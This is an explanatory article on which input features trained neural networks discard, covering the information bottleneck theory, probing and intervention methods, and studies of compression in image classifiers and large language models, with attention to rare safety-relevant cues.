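# What trained networks discard, and whether safety-relevant features are lost

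## What does it mean for a trained network to discard a feature?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts the many numbers in this function, called weights, until the outputs mostly match the right answers in a large set of examples. A feature is any property of the input, such as an object's colour, the tense of a verb, or the shape of a group of stones on a Go board. The trained network responds to some features and ignores others. Most of this selection is harmless; a network that tells cats from dogs, for example, can ignore the wallpaper behind the animal.

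Several theories describe learning as a kind of compression and so imply which features a network should discard. The best known are the information bottleneck and minimum description length. Under the information bottleneck, a good representation keeps what predicts the label and as little else as possible. Minimum description length favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Testing these theories requires a more precise definition of "discard", because a network can fail to respond to a feature in quite different ways.

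An imaginary image classifier illustrates the differences. It takes a picture of the road ahead of a vehicle and outputs a probability for each of two answers, "stop" and "proceed". About one picture in a thousand contains a small yellow sign warning that the bridge ahead is closed, and nothing else in those pictures gives a reason to stop. The sign is a cue, a feature that would help the network give the right answer if the network responded to it.

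### Layers, loss and bits

The classifier works in stages called layers. The first layer computes weighted sums of the pixels' brightness values, applies a simple non-linear rule to each sum (such as setting negative values to zero), and passes on the resulting list of numbers. The next layer does the same to that list. A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers it holds there after processing the input. The last layer turns the final representation into probabilities.

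Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A probability of 1/2 on the right answer gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 0.99 gives about 0.014 bits. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples.

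Entropy, written H, is the lowest average loss a predictor can reach if it knows only how often each outcome occurs. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. For the warning sign, which is present in one picture in a thousand, it is only 0.0114 bits, because "no sign" is nearly always right. Entropy is also a lower limit on the average length of the code needed to send the outcomes to another person, an interpretation that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces to Claude Shannon's 1948 work.

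Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one variable tells about another. It is the fall in entropy:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Suppose that half of the pictures contain the sign, and that one unit outputs 1 for 90 per cent of the pictures with the sign and 0 for 90 per cent of those without. Knowing the unit's output lowers the entropy of the sign from 1 bit to 0.47, so the unit carries 0.53 bits about it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, using BERT, a language model from Google. In their data, the part of speech of an English word had an entropy of 3.61 bits. About 0.23 bits remained given BERT's representation of the word, so the mutual information was roughly 3.4 bits.

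The data processing inequality limits what later layers can do. If a representation Z₂ depends on the input only through an earlier representation Z₁, then

I(Y;Z₂) ≤ I(Y;Z₁)

Later layers cannot regain what an earlier layer lost. If the next layer received only the unit above, no calculation could extract more than 0.53 bits about the sign, and a further stage that flipped the unit's value one time in ten would reduce that maximum to 0.32 bits. The inequality applies to everything one layer passes to the next, taken together. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate list of numbers for each word or image patch and copies information between the lists in a step called attention. One list can therefore gain information about a feature from other lists, but the layer as a whole cannot.

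### Four outcomes for one warning sign

The classifier's early layers may shrink the picture so coarsely that the sign's few yellow pixels blend into the hedge behind it. Pictures with and without the sign then produce nearly the same numbers. The feature is *erased*, meaning that no practical method can recover it from the representation. The data processing inequality implies that later layers cannot restore it either.

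The network may instead keep information about the sign without using it. Some activations in the middle layers rise whenever the sign is present, and an engineer can easily detect the sign from them, but the output remains "proceed" whether they are high or low. Such a feature is *unused*. Retraining only the last layer might make the network use it, but would not recover an erased feature.

A third classifier keeps the yellow pixels, the black lettering and their positions. This is enough information to infer "bridge closed", but none of its layers combines it, so the feature was *never computed*.

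In the remaining outcome, the network can still answer correctly. An early layer detects the sign and pushes the output towards "stop". Later layers retain only "stop", so nobody could tell from their numbers whether the reason was the sign, a red light or a pedestrian. This feature was *used then dropped*, and an engineer who examined only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network had never responded to it. Language models do something similar with the words they read. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, information about the next word becomes easier to read off from layer to layer, while information about the current and previous words fades. Part of the fading looks like active removal. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that more than 80 per cent of the neurons that detect a particular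 word or word fragment also push the representation away from it.

Whether a feature counts as erased also depends on which numbers one examines. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to models that handle both images and text, asked whether a certain object was present, and then tried to read the object's colour from the models' internal layers and output scores. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best internal layer gave the colour with 85 per cent accuracy. The output scores of the top two candidate answers, in effect "yes" and "no", settle the model's answer, but they gave the colour with only 14 per cent accuracy, where chance is 12 per cent. The top thirty or forty output scores gave it with 84 per cent accuracy.

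### What a probe shows

Researchers usually read features from a representation by training a small classifier called a probe. For the warning sign, they would label thousands of pictures by whether the sign is present, record the network's activations at, say, layer 10, and train the probe to predict the labels from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, layer 10 contains information about the sign.

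A probe can succeed at reading a feature from a network's activations even if the network never learned that feature. Networks with random weights already pass on much of their input. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports that an object's colour could be read perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image classifier. A high score may also reflect the probe's own learning. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control in which researchers give words random labels, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Non-linear probes often score well on this control, which casts doubt on their high scores on other tasks.

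*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, since the information may be absent or the probe may not be expressive enough. The first explanation corresponds to an erased feature, and the second to one that the network never computed. In Belinkov's account, the deepest limitation is that researchers train the probe separately from the network. A probe therefore establishes that a representation correlates with a feature, but gives no evidence that the network's output depends on that feature.

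### Testing for use by intervention

To find out whether a network's output depends on a feature, one has to change the feature inside the representation and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing grammatical features from BERT's representations. They trained a linear probe for a feature, deleted the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

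Two features that were both easy to read behaved in opposite ways:

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |

Removing part-of-speech information badly hurt performance, and supplying the label again, with some further training, restored it. Removing information about where phrases start did no harm, but this was tested only at the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. We therefore cannot tell from a null result at one layer alone whether the network ignores a feature or has already used it. The deletion is also imprecise, because it removes only what a linear probe can find and may also remove correlated features. For that reason,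 *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two methods that remove features more precisely.

The other kind of intervention is a swap. For the road classifier, we would take two pictures identical except for the sign, run the network on the picture without it, replace the numbers at one layer with those from the other picture, and see whether the output moves towards "stop". *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 such pairs, including an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and in 6 of the edited ones. Yet in about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50 per cent. Swapping states in the middle layers had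 little effect on the answer, but swapping them in late layers did change it, with the sharpest jump at layer 27.

This is good evidence that a feature can be readable well before it has any influence, but weaker evidence about where the influence comes from. Zhou and colleagues overwrote only the numbers at the final position of the prompt, and the jump at layer 27 occurred during attention, when the model copies information from other positions. The leg count may have been stored in the image positions all along, where later layers could use it and the earlier swaps did not affect it.

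### Why mutual information cannot settle the matter

Measuring the mutual information between a feature and a representation can't replace these experiments, because a network can preserve its whole input. Let S be the input, R the representation and T any feature of S. The data processing inequality gives I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R). If R determines S exactly, then S is a function of R, and the same inequality gives I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S), so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues used this argument to show that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, provided that no two sentences share a representation.

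Language models generally meet that condition. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that models of the standard design almost surely give different prompts different representations, ignoring effects such as rounding. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the internal states. Anything that follows from the text, such as whether its number of words is prime, can then be recovered too, so the model has discarded nothing as measured by mutual information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accordingly treats efficient computation as the difficult part of recovery. Zero mutual information would prove that a feature was erased, but a high value doesn't show whether the network uses the feature, ignores it or never worked it out.

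### Usable information

The repair is to measure information relative to a reader with limited powers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, and they are useless to anyone who cannot. So Xu and colleagues fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes, and define

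H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor in V reaches when it predicts Y from X

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss in the family without access to X. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

Changing the warning sign example slightly shows how mutual information differs from the information a linear probe can use. Suppose the sign has two lamps, each lit half the time independently of the other, and the bridge is closed exactly when one lamp is lit and the other is dark. Together, the lamps determine whether the bridge is closed, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with its status. A linear probe can only add up evidence from each lamp separately, and neither lamp provides any on its own. The probe's best prediction is therefore always a 1/2 probability that the bridge is closed, and the usable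 information is zero. If an added layer computes "exactly one lamp lit", the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the information a linear probe can use rises from 0 to 1 bit.

Although Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds for it. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it better by saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

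The definition also takes much of the heat out of a dispute about probes. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most accurate probe available, however complex, since it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. Others preferred simple probes, which they thought more faithful to what the network had worked out. Each side was measuring I_V for a different V. Comparing a simple reader with a powerful one is in fact what separates the four outcomes:

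| Outcome | Simple probe | Powerful probe | Changing the feature in the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | fails | fails | nothing there to change |
| Unused | succeeds | succeeds | output stays the same |
| Never computed | fails | succeeds, by doing the missing work itself | no ready-made signal to change |
| Used then dropped | succeeds early, fails late | succeeds early, fails late | output changes if the change comes early |

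These patterns are typical, but their boundaries depend on the choice of reader. A two-layer probe may detect a feature that a linear probe misses. The relevant reader for predicting behaviour is the rest of the network, while for an engineer checking a network before release, it is the best probe the engineer has the resources to train. Finzi and colleagues have since extended the idea from single features to whole data sets, with a measure of how much structure a limited observer can learn from the data, excluding what looks random to that observer.

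### What makes a cue safety-relevant

A safety-relevant cue is one whose neglect can cause serious harm, however little it adds to the average training loss. This definition doesn't depend on rarity or difficulty, which people easily confuse with safety relevance. Rarity is how seldom the cue occurs in the data. Hermann and Lampinen define difficulty as the minimum complexity of the network needed to extract the feature. For example, a single linear layer is enough to read one lamp, while the two-lamp rule needs at least one more layer. A red traffic light is safety-relevant, common and easy to extract, whereas an unusual butterfly on the windscreen is rare but has no bearing on safety.

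Cross-entropy loss depends on how often a cue occurs and how much it improves the prediction, but not on what happens to the passengers. The best classifier that ignores the bridge sign has an average loss at most 0.0114 bits above the best one that uses it, because a cue cannot reduce the average loss by more than its own entropy. If the sign appeared in one picture in a million, the limit would be about 0.00002 bits. Both limits would be the same if the sign advertised a café, unless the engineers gave the bridge pictures extra weight in training.

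## What does the information bottleneck theory predict, and did its experiments hold up?

Naftali Tishby and colleagues published the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for summarising data, and Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied it to neural networks by treating each layer as a summary of the input. Write X for the input, Y for the label and Z for the representation at some layer. The ideal representation minimises

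I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The positive number β sets the weight of information about the label, I(Z;Y), relative to information about the input, I(X;Z). At β = 5, storing up to five bits about the input is worthwhile for each bit gained about the label. When β is small enough, the best summary stores nothing. As β grows, the best summary approaches the smallest one that loses no information about the label.

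The mathematics also fixes how the ideal encoder, the map from inputs to representations, treats each input. It assigns input x to code z with a probability proportional to

p(z) × exp(−βD)

where p(z) is the share of all inputs that receive code z, and D measures the mismatch between the label probabilities for x and those for the inputs that share z. Inputs with the same label probabilities get the same treatment, so whatever else distinguishes them disappears from the representation. A network that sorts cats from dogs should lose even the colour of the fur, unless the colour is evidence of the species.

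Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that a network ought to compress. With n training examples, the error in estimating I(Z;Y) is at most of the order of K/√n, where K is the effective number of different codes, about 2 to the power I(X;Z). Each extra bit about the input doubles K, so the same guarantee then requires four times as many examples. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", where generalisation means good performance on inputs outside the training set. This conclusion is stronger than the bound supports, because a network without the guarantee may still perform well. They expected existing training methods to move towards the optimum but not to reach it.

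### A coin and a rare cue

A small example shows what the objective implies for a rare cue. Let the input consist of a fair coin A and a cue C, which is on in one input in 10,000. The label Y equals A when C is off and the opposite of A when C is on. A predictor that knows only A has a loss of at least 0.00147 bits per input, the entropy of the cue, and a predictor that knows both has a loss of zero. At β = 2 the options compare as follows:

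| Z stores | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.99853 | −0.99706 |
| A and C | 1.00147 | 1 | −0.99853 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Here, storing only Y minimizes the objective at every β above 1. By the data processing inequality, I(X;Z) is never smaller than I(Z;Y), so the objective is at least (1 − β)I(Z;Y). When β is above 1, this bound is at least (1 − β)H(Y), which Z = Y reaches exactly. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved this result for every task in which the input determines the label. Below β = 1, storing nothing is optimal.

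The encoder needs the cue to compute Y, but Y carries no information about the cue. Given Z = 1, the probability that C was on is still one in 10,000. The encoder therefore uses the cue and then drops it. If the labels never depended on C, storing it would add 0.00147 bits without helping to predict Y, so the optimal encoder would ignore it at every β. Both results hold even if the cue is common. The objective penalises information that is irrelevant to the label, and in this example it doesn't penalise rarity.

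But that conclusion applies to the exact optimum. A network that stores A and ignores the cue is only 0.003 bits worse at β = 2, so training that gets close to the optimum could easily stop there. Training can also miss the optimum by more than that. When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with the bottleneck objective, it stored nothing until β reached about 2.2, although the theory predicts that it should start storing information at β = 1.

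Rarity also matters when the labels are noisy. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss when the cue is off and always 1 when it is on. Recording that the cue is on now takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and provides 1 bit of information about the label, so the optimal encoder discards the cue until β exceeds roughly 13.3. For a cue that is on half the time, the threshold is about 2.4. In the original example, inputs with the cue on could share a code with common inputs that had the same label. Here no common input has the same label probabilities, so the rare inputs need their own code, and the factor p(z) in the encoder formula makes the encoder less likely to assign inputs to a code that few inputs use.

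### The two-phase experiment

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy loss, which rewards information about the label but does not penalise I(X;Z). If networks still compress their inputs, the cause must lie in the training process. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported observing this compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a tiny network, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, to sort inputs into two classes. There were 4,096 equally likely inputs, so a layer that kept everything would hold 12 bits about the input. The hidden units applied tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they cut the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with its bin number, and counted how often each pattern of bins occurred with each input and label. They repeated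 this throughout training and plotted I(X;Z) against I(Z;Y) for every layer.

Early in training, the layers gained information about both the input and the label, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the fitting phase. In the much longer compression phase that followed, the layers lost information about the input but kept their information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each weight change from a small random batch of examples. At first the batches largely agree on the direction of change, and the weights drift that way. Later the disagreement between batches outweighs their average, and the weights diffuse at random. On this account, diffusion moves the weights towards states that keep as little information about the input as a low training error allows, and this is why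 deep networks generalise so well.

This would have been a powerful result about which features networks discard, because we could have expected any network trained for long enough to discard whatever was irrelevant to the label.

### Activation functions and irrelevant inputs

The best-known objections came from Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, the updated version of a 2018 conference paper. They reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the more common function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under an estimator that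 does not use bins.

A single hidden unit is enough to show why. Suppose the unit multiplies normally distributed inputs by a weight and applies tanh, and we estimate mutual information by sorting its activations into 30 bins. While the weight is small, the activations lie close to zero. A larger weight spreads them over more bins, so the estimate rises. Once the weight is very large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall into two bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half of the inputs map to zero and the other half spread out further as the weight grows, so the estimate never falls. Since weights start small and grow during training, tanh and binning can make the estimate rise and then fall even if the unit has not learned which information is relevant.

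Experiments didn't support the other parts of the theory either. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness from training, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Compression also didn't track generalisation. ReLU networks generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed while overfitting.

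Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on discarded features. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were noise. The layer's total information about the input rose during training. Its information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first, then fell while its information about the 30 relevant inputs was still rising. The network therefore suppressed irrelevant features while it was fitting the data, without a separate phase, and the measurement of total information did not show this.

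Even this doesn't show that the network erased the irrelevant inputs. To get finite numbers, Saxe and colleagues calculated the information as if the activations contained random noise, although the network ran without any. The fall shows that the irrelevant inputs came to affect the activations less, relative to that noise. A probe that read the exact activations might still have found them.

### What the bins were measuring

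The reply from Tishby's side concerned the binning. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022), a dissertation Tishby supervised, presents that side of the argument. Binning is awkward for ReLU because its activations have no upper limit. Saxe and colleagues divided the range up to the largest activation they saw during training into 100 equal bins, and different choices can give different curves. But better bins could not have answered all of their evidence, because they had found similar results with two estimators that avoid bins, and in linear networks they needed no estimator once they had fixed the amount of noise.

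*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that better bins would not have solved the problem, because I(X;Z) is constant in a tanh network without noise. For practically every setting of the weights, different inputs give different activations, so the representation identifies the input exactly. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;Z) is 12 bits in every layer before, during and after training, and the curves from the 2017 experiment converged on that value when Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller. With continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite. The same kind of argument is used in the proof that language models almost never give two prompts the same representation.

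The true mutual information had therefore never fallen, so Goldfeld and colleagues investigated what the falling estimates were measuring. They built networks with real noise, adding a random number to the output of every hidden unit, so that I(X;Z) became finite and could change. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected accuracy on MNIST, where an image classifier made 51 validation errors instead of 50, but noise of 0.5 raised the count to 2,200. I(X;Z) fell during training in only some of the noisy networks, but it always tracked how tightly the representations clustered.

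Their simplest case has one noisy unit and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, with the first three in one class and the last in the other. If the noise is too weak to blur any of the four activations together, the output carries 2 bits about the input. If training pushes the first three together until the noise hides the gaps between them, the output identifies only the class, which is 0.81 bits of information. Networks without noise also pull inputs of the same class together, and the binned estimate falls because more of those inputs land in the same bin. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020), a tutorial on the theory, also explains the observed compression as clustering.

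Much of what the 2017 experiment found still holds. Training makes inputs with the same label harder to tell apart, as the theory predicts. But how much information is lost depends on how precisely the network's activations are read, so an observed compression phase does not show that any feature was erased.

### Tasks where the input determines the label

Kolchinsky and colleagues raised objections that would hold even if mutual information could be measured perfectly. Most classification data sets give each picture exactly one label. If a network makes no errors on such data, its last layer carries all H(Y) bits of information about the label, and by the data processing inequality so does every earlier layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described later layers as trading some information about the label for more compression. That can happen in their own task, where they made the labels noisy,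 but not in an error-free classifier, where later layers can compress more without making predictions worse. The same results hold approximately when the input nearly, but not quite, determines the label.

A further result is more damaging to the theory as a guide to features, because it shows that the theory can determine how much information to drop without determining which distinctions to drop. Kolchinsky and colleagues penalised the square of I(X;Z), instead of I(X;Z) itself, to make networks trained on MNIST form representations that held less information than the label, so some useful information had to go. In one run, the network sorted the ten digits into three clusters: the 1s, the 7s, and the other eight digits together. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. The digits are about equally common, so any split into groups of eight, one and one gets nearly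 the same score.

When the network was also trained without a penalty to encourage compression, as in ordinary practice, the digits formed loose clusters and the representation retained details of each image that had no bearing on its class. Here too, the network could label the digits correctly without discarding irrelevant features.

### Where compression does appear

Later studies have found compression in ReLU networks under particular conditions. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) report that Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found it can occur when the task mixes relevant with irrelevant information. That fits with the linear network that suppressed its 70 noise inputs, and it suggests that the presence of irrelevant input matters more than the activation function. Spiridonov and colleagues also cite a study that saw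 both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier, and a review which concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, a 2024 conference paper, described the two-phase hypothesis as only partially verified, for tiny networks or special types of network.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) still defend the idea in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic puzzles such as division modulo 96. Networks trained on such tasks often show "grokking", in which they memorise the training examples quickly but only learn to answer new ones correctly much later. On the division task, the training error effectively vanished after about 5,000 steps, while performance on new problems was best at about 100,000. The estimated I(X;Z) peaked around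 the time the network began to generalise and settled when it had finished. De Mello Koch and Ghosh interpret the long second stage as a useful kind of forgetting. The matching timing suggests that compression helps networks generalise, but it comes from two small algorithmic tasks, and a common cause could explain it just as well.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi took a different route and changed the quantity being measured. Their *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) is built around synergy, the information that features carry about the label only in combination. They define it as

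Syn = I(X;Y) − average over features i of [I(X without i;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)]

In the coin example, A alone gives 0.99853 bits about the label and C alone gives none, so the synergy is 0.00147 bits. If the cue were on half the time, the task would match the two-lamp sign, and the synergy would be 1 bit. Westphal and colleagues argue that networks that combine their inputs synergistically generalise better. They build the penalty term of their objective from this measure, with extra weight on outputs that tend to occur with the correct label.

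When the earlier experiments were repeated with five activation functions, the standard estimate showed compression only for tanh, while the new one showed it for all five, including ReLU. This doesn't revive the original claim that ReLU networks lose information about their input, because the new estimate measures a different quantity. That quantity may turn out to be a better indicator of learning, but it has a weakness as a guide to rare cues, because a cue that matters in one input in 10,000 contributes almost nothing to an average of this kind.

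### Adding the cost of the encoder

Another gap in the original argument for compression is that it assumed the encoder was fixed in advance, whereas a network learns its encoder from the same examples on which it is then judged. An encoder could, for example, be a lookup table of the training pictures and their labels. With two equally common classes, it would output one bit per picture, the correct label, so it would be perfectly compressed by the bottleneck objective but useless on new pictures. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, cite a construction of this kind by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues as proof that the classical criterion fails for learned encoders.

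Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) repaired the theory by adding a term for the encoder's complexity, defined as the mutual information between the learned encoder and the training set. This term measures how much the encoder would change if the training examples were different. It is very large for the lookup table, which records every example, and zero for an encoder that does not depend on the examples. According to Yang and colleagues, the result was the first rigorous guarantee of generalisation based on the information bottleneck. So compression of the representation can help to explain generalisation, provided that the complexity has not moved into the encoder.

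Yang and colleagues derive a similar correction by a short route. Write Xᵐ for the m training inputs, Zᵐ for their representations and φ for the learned encoder. Then

I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ|φ) + I(Xᵐ;φ)

The first term on the right is the old bottleneck term with the encoder held fixed, and the second accounts for the encoder itself. A computer stores the weights with finite precision, so the second term cannot exceed the average number of bits needed to write them down. Yang and colleagues point out that this number of bits is a description length, the central quantity in the other main account of learning as compression.

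The correction changes what the coin example implies. The original objective penalizes only the contents of Z, so the encoder can detect the cue and flip the answer without penalty. If an objective also penalized the encoder's complexity, detecting C and combining it with A would add to the penalty. The benefit would still be 0.00147 bits per input, so the cue would be worth learning only with enough examples for the total benefit to exceed the added penalty. Rarity would then make a cue less likely to be learned, even when the input fully determines the label.

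Engineers can also use the bottleneck as a training method. In networks with built-in noise, they can add I(X;Z) to the loss and choose β themselves. Some have done this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These networks compress because they were designed to, so their compression is little evidence of what ordinary training does.

### Recovering a layer's input

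In October 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well each layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, rather than measuring mutual information. They examined nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks are convolutional, meaning that each layer applies the same small filters to one patch of its input at a time. For every layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, recorded the layer's output for that patch, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. They then scored the decoder on another 8,000 images by R², the share of the variation in the patches that it recovers, where 1 means perfect reconstruction.

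Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, recoverability fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

Most of this fall has little to do with learning, although it looks like the compression that Tishby predicted. Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same patches with random filters in place of the trained ones. In five of the nine networks, the average difference was about 0.01 or less, within the uncertainty from the choice of decoder. In the other four, the trained filters let through less than the random ones, with the largest gap, 0.103, in AlexNet. Trained filters can also preserve more than random ones. ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small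 pictures in ten classes, scored 0.039 above its random version.

The best predictor of recoverability was the number of independent directions in which a layer's input varies, relative to the layer's number of output channels. For example, four layers of ResNet50 have the same dimensions, and each nominally compresses its input by a factor of nine, but their recoverability scores were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The patches entering the layer that scored 0.85 varied in only about half as many directions as those entering the other three, so there was less information to lose.

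Small average differences between trained and random filters can also result from larger effects that cancel. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained filters onto random ones. In ResNet50, copying the directions to which the filters respond raised recoverability by 0.035. Copying the relative strengths of those directions lowered it by 0.021, and copying how often the units fire lowered it by 0.022. The net effect of training in that network was −0.003. Training evidently makes the filters more selective in some respects and better matched to their input in others, and which effect is larger varies by network.

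These scores are lower bounds, because stronger decoders recovered more from the layers that compress their input most. Each score also describes only one layer, which can pass on everything it receives after earlier layers have removed most of the picture. This may be why the last layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 when trained on ten classes and 0.75 when trained on a hundred. For rare cues, the more serious limitation is that R² gives most weight to whatever varies most across the patches. A mark that appears in one picture in 10,000 contributes almost nothing to that variation, so a layer could remove it entirely and still score close to 1.

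## Do large language models throw input information away?

Two recent papers seem to contradict each other but can both be right. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of language models as lossy compression, which permanently discards part of the original, as a JPEG file discards subtle variations of colour. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that these models almost never give two different prompts the same representation, and call them lossless. The first result concerns how a model arranges its representations at a coarse scale, while the second concerns whether any difference between prompts survives at all.

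Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then adjusts it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

### Estimating compression in a large model

Sorting every activation into bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did for their tiny network, would take far too much memory in a large model, so Conklin and colleagues use a "soft-entropy" estimator. They rescale each hidden state to length 1, which makes it a point on a sphere, and scatter 100 random reference points over the same sphere. For each state, they divide a total weight of 1 among the reference points, giving more weight to points that lie in nearly the same direction. The average of these weights over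 all tokens is a probability distribution over the 100 points. Its entropy, divided by the largest possible value and averaged over layers, is H(Z). H(Z) is near 1 if the states point evenly in all directions and near 0 if they all point the same way.

The same calculation, restricted to the states that share a label x, gives H(Z|X=x). The estimated mutual information is then

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X=x)

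Suppose there were only four reference points and the states as a whole were spread evenly over them, so that H(Z) is 1. If each token's states were split evenly between two of the points, H(Z|X=x) would be 1/2 for every token, and I(X;Z) would also be 1/2.

Ideally, X would be all the text up to the current token and Y all the text after it. But most long passages occur only once, which leaves nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore use n-grams, short runs of tokens, as labels. X is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and Y is an equally short run of the tokens that follow. Z is the state of a single token, whatever the label's length.

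Conklin and colleagues measure how well a model compresses with the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which divides the information the model holds about the following text by the information it holds about the preceding text. They treat a ratio of 1, where the two amounts are equal, as the information bottleneck's bound on optimal compression.

### Which models approach the bound

OLMo2 is a family of open models whose developers published weights from many points in training. In the 7-billion-weight (7B) model, the hidden states first gained information about the following text. As the loss levelled off, they began to lose information about the preceding text, and this slow second phase took up most of pretraining. The ratio rose towards 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported the same sequence in small networks, but others disputed their finding. The 32B model went through both phases too, but the 1B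 model finished only the first, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Pythia 1.4B, from another open family, trained on about 300 billion tokens and compressed well late in training, whereas SmolLM2 1.7B trained on 11 trillion and failed to approach the bound. The larger Pythia 6.9B, trained on the same 300 billion tokens as Pythia 1.4B, was still in the first phase when its training ended. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough weights for the complexity of its data, and that Pythia 6.9B had not trained for long enough.

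They then compared 47 open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The ratio correlated with the average score at 0.52. Information about the following text barely correlated with the score on its own (0.08), and information about the current token correlated negatively (−0.38). What they call preference information correlated most strongly (0.76). To measure it, they took prompts with two answers, one preferred by human raters and one rejected, and used "preferred" or "rejected" as the label in the formula above.

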